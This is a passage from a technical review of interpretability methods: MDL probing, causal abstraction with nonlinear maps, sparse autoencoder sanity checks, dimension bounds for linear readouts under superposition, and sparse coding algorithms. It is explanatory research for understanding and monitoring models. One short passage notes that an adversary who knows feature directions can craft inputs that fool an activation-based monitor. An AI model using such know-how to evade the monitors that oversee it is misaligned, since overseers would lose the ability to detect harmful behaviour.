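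A month before, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a way to measure it in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. She sends the first 0.1 percent uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, which brings the total to 0.2 percent. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in steps that roughly double the total. The length of the message is

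```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1)
```

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short message. In another version Alice sends the probe's weights as well, using less precision for weights whose exact values matter little, and the two versions gave similar results.

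Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an earlier language model. At its lowest layer, which ignores context, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent). But the message was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones, or about 0.18 and 0.32 bits per word. The probe could memorise the random tags, but only with more examples and more weights. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while message length ranked them correctly in all ten.

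Message length includes the effort of finding the readout, which V-information and the multiplication counts for Gemma leave out. Even if an SAE didn't change the best accuracy a probe could reach, it could still be worthwhile if it let the probe reach that accuracy with fewer labels.

But a short message doesn't prove that training put the information there. Voita and Titov also replaced the weights in every ELMo layer above the lowest with random ones. The part-of-speech message still fell from 462 kilobits at the lowest layer to 294 in the random layers, because those layers mix in neighbouring words. Training those layers reduced it further, to 192 kilobits.

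### When the encoder does the work

None of these measures includes the computation used to produce the representation. If the encoder computes the answer itself, as in the extreme case described earlier, a simple readout will be accurate even if the network cannot do the task.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case of this in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

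To test this, an analyst trains an alignment map, an invertible function that re-encodes the network's activation so that certain coordinates should hold the variable. The analyst then takes a second sentence, in which the first person named does the giving, and copies those coordinates from that sentence's code into the Juana sentence's code. The inverse map turns the result back into an activation, and the network continues from there. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

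Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or similar linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction, any network matches any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
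- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Each input has its own activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and write the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinates. Every output is reachable, so the map's inverse can send each swapped code to an activation that produces the desired answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the sentence task, nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these untrained models did not meet the theorem's last assumption. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

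Restricting the map to linear functions therefore gives a more believable result, but accuracy alone can't justify that restriction. As an analyst allows more complex maps, the best achievable accuracy never falls, and it eventually reaches 100 percent for wrong algorithms as well as right ones. A map that is too simple misses variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while one that is too complex computes those variables itself. To choose the right level of complexity, the analyst would need to know how the network stores its variables, which is what the analysis was supposed to find out. Penalizing the map's complexity in bits, following Voita and Titov, would give a definite answer, but the weight given to complexity relative to accuracy would still be a convention.

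Testing on new material helps somewhat. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Linear maps also have some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found such variables in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

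### Whether a simple encoder is enough

An SAE's encoder, one linear layer followed by a threshold, is much simpler than those maps. Its training is also safer in one respect, because it rewards only sparse reconstruction and doesn't use the reader's question. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, trained their maps to maximise the same accuracy that would later count as evidence.

The restriction is looser than it sounds, though. A linear readout on an SAE's code is a neural network with one hidden layer, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that such a network can represent any function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. Here the hidden layer is the SAE's dictionary, which is very wide. Even purely linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Parasite Features* by making a model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to the subject's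 gender.

Copying part of one activation into another can give a misleading result even with only two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second sets the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). An analyst copies the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the "woman" activation to the "man" activation. This adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes "are". The copy moved the gender difference into the verb coordinate, which makes it seem that the network uses gender to choose the verb.

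Sutter and colleagues found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B. According to a hypothesis from a benchmark, the model adds two-digit numbers using an internal variable for carrying the one. Rotations alone could not reveal this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could, and swapping the variable changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet when the researchers deleted those two coordinates, the model's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model therefore hardly needed them for addition, unless other components made up for the loss, as can happen.

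SAEs have a similar problem with untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. But the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Either kind of feature can be used to find certain words, but a reader who wants to know what the network learned cannot tell from the score which kind they have.

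In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. In one version they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In others they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, or let them move only slightly from random starting points. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. An SAE can therefore produce interpretable features that support accurate probes even when its encoder or decoder directions are random or nearly random.

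The restriction also doesn't lead to a single answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model uses.

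A reader who wants to monitor a model doesn't need to know whether the model relies on a feature, since a feature that predicts harassment on new text is useful either way. Testing claims about how the model works requires further controls, which add to the one-off compute needed for re-encoding. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE and each randomised baseline they compared it with.

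## How many dimensions a linear readout needs

In superposition, features interfere with one another, and a linear readout picks up the interference. Adding dimensions reduces it, and so does using a readout that does more computation, so each can partly replace the other. The theory of compressed sensing, which deals with reconstructing a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them, quantifies this tradeoff.

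### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed list of weights bᵢ whose dot product with x is within some tolerance ε of zᵢ for every input under consideration.

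The weights that read a feature need not match the direction that stores it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with the "cat" direction is the strength of "cat" plus 0.6 times the strength of "happy", which is wrong whenever "happy" is active. The weights (1, −0.75) give the strength of "cat" alone, because their dot product with the "happy" direction is zero. For the same reason, an SAE's encoder row and decoder column for one feature can differ.

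This remedy stops working once features outnumber dimensions, because a nonzero list of *d* weights can score zero on at most *d* − 1 independent directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example with two yes-or-no features stored in a single number, x = z₁ − z₂. Suppose each feature is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. A readout that uses x for the first feature and −x for the second, and sets negative values to zero, is wrong only when both are active, once in 10,000 inputs. It explains 99 percent of the variance in each feature. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are, because it can't set to zero the negative values that the other feature produces.

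### Readouts that must work for every combination

In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed that about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough to recover any code with *k* active features exactly, if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Of all the codes that would produce the activation, the readout selects the one whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values. This requires solving a new optimisation problem for each activation, and the next section covers the algorithms.

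Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions the same task takes if the readout has to be linear. Their two bounds nearly meet:

```
enough for some linear readout:   d of order k² log m
needed by every linear readout:   d of order (k² / log k) · log(m/k)
```

For a million features with 100 active at once, a nonlinear readout needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one needs about 20,000. These estimates use natural logarithms and ignore constant factors. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

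The required dimension grows with the square of *k* because interference from the active features adds up. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*, then *k* active features can disturb a reading by at most ε. Random directions overlap by about 1/√*d*, so keeping the overlap below ε/*k* requires *d* of order *k*²/ε². The factor of log *m* arises because the limit has to hold for all pairs at once, and a million features form half a trillion pairs.

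The lower bound is harder to prove, since it has to rule out every choice of directions and weights. Garg and colleagues consider the table of all overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ. It has *m* rows and *m* columns, but its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most *d*. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The mathematician Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and entries below ε/*k* everywhere else must have a high rank, of order *k*²/log *k* times the logarithm of its size. If *d* is smaller than that, some pair of features overlaps by more than ε/*k*.
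2. The same holds for any group of *m*/(4*k* + 1) features, about 2,500 in the example, so every such group contains an overlapping pair.
3. Turán's theorem gives the number of links a network must have if every group of a certain size contains one. It implies that some readout overlaps by more than ε/*k* with at least 2*k* other features.
4. At least *k* of these overlaps have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those *k* features shifts the reading by more than ε, although the feature being read is absent.

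The bound still holds if you add a constant and a ReLU to the readout, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. Thresholds can reduce the average error, as in the example with two features in one number, but they don't help with the worst combination of features.

The figure of 20,000 for 100 active features is an extrapolation. The lower bound holds only if the tolerance ε is above √5·*k*^1.5/√*m*. With a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, that allows at most 36 active features. Garg and colleagues consider this a mild restriction because they expect *k* to be of order log *m*, and Shi and colleagues state the bound only for that range. A second version, for yes-or-no features, is meant to cover every *k* below √*m*, or 1,000 here, but its proof applies Alon's result to the same groups, which with a million features works only up to *k* = 62.

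With the constants in the proof, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions for this example, more than giving each feature its own dimension would.

### Readouts that work for typical combinations

Few inputs activate the worst possible set of features. To see what happens on an ordinary one, suppose that all active features have strength one, that the directions are random with length one, and that the readout scores the activation against each direction in turn. The score of feature i is

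```
aᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)      (sum over the other active features j)
```

The second term is the interference. Each overlap aᵢ·aⱼ has mean zero and variance 1/*d*, because the *d* squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to one and are equal on average. The variances add, so the interference has a standard deviation of √((*k* − 1)/*d*) if feature i is active and √(*k*/*d*) if it is not.

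With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, these standard deviations are 0.155 and 0.156. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and an inactive feature exceeds it about 0.07 percent of the time. With a million features, that gives about 690 false alarms per activation. With 20,000 dimensions, the standard deviation falls to 0.071, and there would be less than one false alarm per million activations.

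At 4,096 dimensions, each reading is right 99.9 percent of the time, but nearly seven out of eight features above the threshold are false alarms. The ratio is no better when reading only one feature, because a typical feature is active on one activation in 10,000 and its readout gives a false alarm on about seven in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 0.74 leaves about one false alarm per activation and misses about five of the 100 active features. However, a feature with a strength of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from the interference at any threshold.

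Interference grows only with √*k* here because random overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign and interference grows with *k*. At 4,096 dimensions, the 100 features that overlap most with a given feature would together add about 6.2 to its score, six times as much as the feature itself. At 20,000 dimensions, they would still add 2.8.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns the typical case into a theorem. All *m* readings are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

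```
d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)
```

This grows with *k*, while the worst-case bound grows almost as fast as *k*². For the running example, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, it gives about 15,300 dimensions. The theorem applies to a set of active features chosen before the directions are drawn at random, while Garg and colleagues require one choice of directions to work for every set. Both results can be true because any particular set works under most choices of directions, even if every choice fails on a few sets. Vompa also simulated 40,000 activations for each of many settings, with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, their frequency approached the normal-distribution estimate used for the false-alarm counts above.

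Vompa's formula is a sufficient condition and asks for more than the task requires. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated where the transition from failure to success occurs for random directions. The largest of *m* normally distributed readings is typically about √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above average, and the smallest of *k* is about √(2 ln *k*) below. A threshold separates active from inactive features if both excursions fit into the gap of one between them, so

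```
d ≈ k · (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²
```

That is about 6,900 dimensions for the example. The best threshold at that size is about 0.63, higher than 0.5 because far more inactive features could wrongly cross it than active ones could fall below it. This leaves about 0.2 errors per activation on average. A threshold fixed at 0.5 needs about 11,000 dimensions.

| Readout (a million features, 100 active) | Must work for | Dimensions |
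|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every combination | 20,000, ignoring constants |
| Linear with the best threshold | Typical combinations | 6,900 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | 920, ignoring constants |
| Sparse optimisation | Typical combinations | 1,840 to 2,760 |

The range in the last row covers two standard methods that Li and colleagues use for comparison. The 920 is lower only because it leaves out the constant. So on typical inputs, nonlinear computation reduces the width needed by a factor of about 2.5 to 4, far less than the worst-case formulas suggest. This advantage disappears as active features become extremely rare, because both kinds of readout then need about 2*k* ln *m* dimensions. Shi and colleagues organise their survey by class of readout and note that bounds which appear to conflict often assume different readouts, inputs or measures of error.

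### Directions and inputs that are not random

Random directions are hard to improve on. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) starts from a classical limit. If a linear readout reads every feature at full strength, its average squared overlap with the other features is at least (*m* − *d*)/(*d*(*m* − 1)), where *m* is the number of features and *d* is the number of dimensions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0156, the same as for random directions. Rearranging the directions can't reduce the average interference as long as all features are equally likely to be active.

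Trained dictionaries have slightly more interference than random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, and calculated the interference under the best linear readout for each. The mean squared interference was 0.5 to 20 percent above the limit, while random matrices of the same shapes were within 0.05 percent of it. If every feature had the 20 percent excess, the 690 false alarms would become about 1,750, but a small number of features account for much of the excess. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7 percent of the limit, so the excess seems to come from what the model has learned. However, these results describe dictionary directions, which may differ from the directions the model uses.

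Some features also tend to occur together. "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, and Vompa points out that their interference then helps, because each is evidence for the other. The interference does harm on a phrase like "Christmas in July", where the readout has to distinguish the two. Someone who knows the directions can also choose inputs whose active features all push one reading the same way. Li and colleagues proved that the *k*² growth returns in this case, for readouts that detect pairs of features. A monitor that rarely errs on ordinary text could therefore still be easy to fool deliberately.

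### Moving the nonlinear work into the encoder

All these limits assume that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Without that assumption, a linear readout can manage with very few dimensions. In one construction that Li and colleagues cite, the encoder numbers the features and writes down a polynomial that is zero at the active ones. If features 2 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

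```
(y − 2)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 14y³ + 69y² − 140y + 100
```

and the code is the list −14, 69, −140, 100. To check feature 3, the reader sets y to 3, which makes the polynomial a fixed weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant. The result is 4, so feature 3 is inactive. For feature 5 the result is zero. Four numbers are enough for any two active features out of a million, and 200 are enough for any 100. But with 100 active features the numbers can have more than a thousand digits, and a tiny error in one of them would ruin the reading. The construction saves width by demanding extreme precision and a highly nonlinear encoder.

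A sparse code, by contrast, uses more dimensions than the activation. Its encoder applies thresholds, so a weighted sum of the code can compute things that no linear readout of the activation can, as with the parity of two bits. Suppose a reader wants to know whether any of 1,000 animal features is active, again with random directions and 4,096 dimensions. With any linear readout of the activation, an active animal feature raises the score on average by at most a fifth of the standard deviation of the interference, so the result is little better than a guess. If an encoder first applies the threshold of 0.74 to each animal feature, the sum of the 1,000 results detects a single animal about 95 percent of the time and gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 activations, because the thresholds remove the interference before it can add up. Encoding the 1,000 features takes about 4.1 million multiplications,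 compared with 4,096 for one linear readout.

The gain is similar for detecting whether two features are both active. In the running example, Li and colleagues' formulas give about 20,600 dimensions for doing this directly from the activation, correctly for every pair, and 6,900 for thresholding single features first and then combining the results.

The only nonlinear step in an ordinary SAE encoder is a threshold on linear scores, so its codes contain the same false alarms and misses as the linear readouts above. An encoder can correct this first estimate, but it then has to repeat much of the computation.

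Vompa tested whether iterative encoding helps, using activations from Qwen3 4B and 32 active features per code. Replacing the activations with a one-pass SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An encoder that picked features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by 0.041 but used roughly 16 times as much arithmetic. Another iterative encoder, which used the same amount of arithmetic but revised all the feature strengths together, raised the loss by 0.132, more than the single pass did. On an image model, both iterative encoders beat the single pass. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong features in the language model, which the one-at-a-time method can remove before they distort the readings of weaker ones.

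## Computing the sparse code of each activation

Vompa's iterative encoders solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation. An ordinary SAE encoder learns from many training examples to predict the solution in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because the encoder is trained once and each prediction afterwards takes little compute. The prediction is less accurate than a full solution, and the compute needed to improve on it varies greatly with the algorithm.

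### The problem and when it is easy

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's *m* directions. Given an activation x, the task is to find the strengths z that solve

```
minimise ‖x − Dz‖²   with at most k non-zero entries in z
```

If the reader knows which features are active, ordinary least squares gives their strengths. Choosing the features is the hard part, because 100 active features can be picked from 16,384 in about 2 × 10^263 ways.

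Finding the sparsest code for an activation is NP-hard in general (Lőrincz, Palotai and Szirtes, 2010, *Sparse and silent coding in neural circuits*). B. K. Natarajan's 1995 proof uses dictionaries that encode a covering puzzle. Suppose each direction in the dictionary has three entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the activation consists of 3,000 ones. A thousand directions can rebuild the activation exactly only if they cover every coordinate once, and deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete.

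Dictionaries whose directions are nearly perpendicular are much easier. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

```
(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²
```

for every z with at most 2*k* non-zero entries. The 2*k* comes from comparing two codes. If two different codes with *k* active features gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2*k* non-zero entries and D would turn it into zero, which the left-hand inequality forbids when δ is below 1. If δ is below about 0.41, a reader can also replace the limit on the number of active features with a penalty on the sum of their absolute strengths and still recover the exact code. That version is convex, so an algorithm can go steadily downhill to the best solution.

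Random dictionaries usually have this property if *d* is large enough, but checking whether a particular dictionary has it is NP-hard. A simpler condition uses only μ, the largest overlap between any two directions. In 2004 Joel Tropp proved that standard algorithms recover any code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features. For 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions, μ is about 0.097, so the guarantee covers at most five active features. The algorithms often work even where such guarantees don't apply. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) found that trained dictionaries failed the relevant conditions by a wide margin, but the algorithms reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

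### Three ways to find the code

A small example shows how the methods differ. As before, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). The example adds "dog", whose direction, (0.96, −0.28), is close to that of "cat". An activation with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 is (2.6, 0.8).

An SAE encoder scores all the features at once. If its rows equal the dictionary's directions, "cat" scores 2.6, "dog" 2.27 and "happy" 2.2. A TopK encoder with k = 2 therefore keeps "cat" and "dog" and drops "happy". "Dog" scores highly only because it overlaps with "cat", and the encoder has no later step to correct for that.

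Matching pursuit selects one feature at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE around it, whose encoder repeats three steps:

1. Score every feature against the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained.
2. Select the feature with the highest score and use the score as its strength.
3. Subtract that amount of the feature's direction from the residual.

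In the example, the first round selects "cat" at 2.6 and leaves a residual of (0, 0.8). "Happy" now scores 0.64 and "dog" −0.22, so the second round selects "happy". These are the right features, but their strengths are wrong because the 2.6 for "cat" includes the part of "happy" that lies along the "cat" direction. Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by recomputing all the selected strengths with least squares after each selection, which gives exactly 2 and 1. Neither version can drop a feature once it has selected it, so an early mistake stays in the code.

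FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the features together. It solves the convex version of the problem:

```
minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)
```

Each iteration scores every feature against the current residual and adds a fixed fraction of each score to that feature's strength. It then moves each strength towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. FISTA also carries over some of the previous iteration's movement, which speeds up convergence. The first iteration, which starts with every strength at zero, is essentially one pass of an SAE encoder.

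With λ at 0.1, the first iteration activates all three features in the example. Removing "dog" takes about 270 more iterations with a step size of 0.4 and no momentum. The final strengths are 1.94 for "cat" and 0.94 for "happy", which are slightly too low because of the penalty.

### What each method costs

The following counts are for one activation of Gemma 2 9B, with *d* = 3,584, *m* = 16,384 and, for the pursuit methods, 100 active features.

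| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 59 million |
| Matching pursuit, with stored overlaps | 60 million |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, with stored overlaps | 140 million |
| Matching pursuit, scoring from scratch each time | 5.9 billion |
| FISTA, 100 iterations | 11.7 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B itself, one token | 8.3 billion |

Each FISTA iteration multiplies by D to rebuild the activation and by D's transpose to score the features, so it takes about twice as many multiplications as an encoder pass. A hundred iterations at one layer take more multiplications than running the token through all 42 layers of the model. Replacing the encoder with FISTA raises the calculated break-even point for Gemma from about 16,500 questions per activation to 3.3 million.

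Matching pursuit can take far less computation, at least in theory. Subtracting a feature changes every other feature's score by a known multiple of the overlap between the two. If the reader has stored all the overlaps, each step after the first needs only 16,384 multiplications. The table of overlaps has 268 million entries, about a gigabyte, and computing it takes as much work as encoding 16,384 activations. The table only has to be computed once, but the work and storage it needs grow with the square of the dictionary's size. For a million features, it would take up four terabytes.

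Running times differ by much more than these counts, because orthogonal matching pursuit has to run its steps one after another, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Mendoza-Smith timed both methods on one GPU, using activations from Pythia-70M and a dictionary of 4,096 features with 64 active at a time. The encoder processed 2.2 million activations a second, and orthogonal matching pursuit processed 207. At those rates, a million tokens would take the encoder half a second and orthogonal matching pursuit 80 minutes. Orthogonal matching pursuit was more accurate, with a reconstruction error of 27.9 percent of the activation's length compared with 36.5 percent for the encoder.

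Restricting the dictionary can avoid much of that slowness. When Mendoza-Smith allowed each direction only seven non-zero entries out of 512, orthogonal matching pursuit processed 13,300 activations a second and cut the error from 57.0 percent to 45.8 percent. Selecting four features per step made it another four times faster, with an error of 46.5 percent. Selecting all 64 at once, much as the encoder does, and then refitting their strengths gave an error of 54.6 percent. So roughly a fifth of the drop from 57.0 to 45.8 percent came from better strengths, and the rest came from a better choice of features. But these restricted dictionaries reconstruct activations worse than ordinary ones, and two language models rated their features as less coherent.

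### Why one pass cannot be exact

The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best available code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an ordinary SAE encoder cannot close the gap completely when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose an encoder with one linear layer, followed by a ReLU, did recover every code with one or two active features. The proof derives a contradiction:

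1. Let W_ij be the score that feature i gets when only feature j is active, at strength one. All the scores come from an activation with *d* coordinates, so the table W has at most *d* independent rows.
2. When feature i is active alone at strength one, its score must be one, so W_ii = 1.
3. When features i and j are both active at strength one, their contributions add, and feature i scores 1 + W_ij. The correct strength is still one, so W_ij = 0.
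4. This holds for every pair, so W has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has *m* independent rows, but *m* is larger than *d*.

With the three arrows at 120 degrees, scoring the activation against each arrow halves the strengths of two equally active features. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4 instead, the weaker one scores −0.1 and the encoder misses it. The theorem implies that no other encoder weights give the right strengths for every pair. An encoder can still find the right features in some cases, as it does here when the two are equally strong, and that may be enough for a reader who only wants to know which features are active.

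O'Neill and colleagues also stress that their theorem is about exact recovery of all possible codes. It is consistent with earlier work showing that one-layer encoders can recover most codes approximately if the codes come from a suitable random distribution. The argument about independent rows also does not apply to encoders with a second layer or a second iteration. The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured.

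### Accuracy against compute

O'Neill and colleagues first measured it on artificial data, where they knew the true codes. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. To compute the score, they paired each true feature with a learned one and averaged the correlations between their strengths, so a perfect match scores 1.

When trained with the true codes as targets, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. Encoders with hidden layers of different widths all overtook the one-layer encoder after about the same total amount of training computation. The same was true in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, where they overtook it at about 3 × 10^14 operations.

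When the methods were given the true dictionary and had to find only the codes, per-input optimisation did best, and the hidden-layer encoders again beat the SAE. When they also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding, which optimises every code separately, scored over 10 percent higher than the others. It used about as much computation as an encoder with 256 hidden units, which is surprisingly little, but the test had only 2,048 samples. Optimising each code separately takes more computation as the number of activations grows, while a trained encoder can be reused.

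The researchers then trained three kinds of encoder, each with 16,896 features, on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small over 406 million tokens. They scored each feature by how well GPT-4o's description of it predicted where it was active.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
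| 100 optimisation steps | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer made encoding take about 11 times as much computation and improved all three figures, but it raised the share of features that never activated from 11 to 22 percent. The per-input method, a locally competitive algorithm in which active features suppress one another, did no better than the SAE on descriptions. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it properly, so this is weak evidence against per-input inference. The descriptions were also based only on each feature's strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to describe.

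### Combinations that training leaves out

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, while FISTA uses only the dictionary and the activation it is encoding. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when familiar features occur in new combinations. In their artificial training data, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test data only with features from the second half. The task was to determine whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5.

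The three arrows show why this makes a linear probe fail. Suppose training includes features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe can classify every training example correctly by learning weights that score 1 on the first arrow and 0 on the second. The arrows add up to zero, so the third must score −1. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the probe outputs the strength of feature 1 minus the strength of feature 3. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which feature 1 exceeds 0.5. A method that searches for the sparsest non-negative code avoids this error, because every activation lies between exactly two arrows or on one of them.

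Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave FISTA the true directions, called an oracle dictionary, and confirmed that the problem is solvable at larger sizes. With 10 features active out of 50 to 10,000, its accuracy on questions about new combinations was about 97 percent. Without the oracle, FISTA has to alternate between finding codes and improving the dictionary, a method they call DL-FISTA. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA was still more accurate than a linear probe, at 92 percent versus 83 percent. At 10,000 features, it largely failed to find the true codes, with a correlation score of about 0.3.

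More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its score rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a JumpReLU SAE got worse. A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem either. In a toy case with three features, an extra layer made the SAE nearly perfect on the pairs of features in its training data, but it still assigned new combinations to those pairs.

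To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, the researchers froze each SAE's dictionary and replaced only the encoder with FISTA. Scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA where it worked. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own codes made no difference once it had converged, as expected for a convex problem. Varying λ over three orders of magnitude improved scores modestly at best. The SAEs' directions were too far from the true ones for any choice of strengths to give the right code.

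The researchers also tried DL-FISTA on two language models. On each of eight text classification datasets, they compared a probe trained on the sparse codes with one trained on the raw activations. The figures are accuracies averaged over three runs.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE codes | DL-FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 features | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 features | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

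On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw probe on six. Its average lead over the raw probe was 0.17 points on both models, less than two extra correct answers in a thousand. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the raw probe needs 2,304 multiplications for each activation. DL-FISTA's 200 iterations need about 15 billion, some seven times as many as running the model itself. These tests contain no deliberately withheld combinations, so they do not show whether DL-FISTA's larger advantage on artificial data carries over to language.

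### Encoder or dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is poor dictionaries, which better inference cannot make up for. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) instead attributes several known faults of SAEs, including concepts split across several features and features that never activate, to the use of one shared encoder for all inputs. It proposes a compromise between a shared encoder and separate optimisation for each input.

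The frozen-dictionary test supports the first view, with an important exception. With 100 features, the TopK SAE had learned nearly correct directions, and FISTA on its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the features the SAE's own encoder activated were correct, so most of the error in that case came from the encoder.

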